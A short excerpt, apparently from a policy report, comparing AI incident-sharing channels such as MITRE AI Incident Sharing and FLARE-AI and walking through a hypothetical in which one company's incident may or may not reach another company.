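| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Trusted organisations | Yes, as an accident, but with little room for the cause | New public case studies; no count of private exchanges |
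| FLARE-AI | Whoever the person reporting selects | Yes, if somebody outside A can observe it | Feedback on early versions |

If A and B both belong to the Forum, A could send B a full causal account tomorrow, but it may choose not to. If B is a smaller company outside the Forum, its best chance of learning about the incident is that somebody notices the scripts in A's released model. However, A retrained the model before release, which may have removed them.
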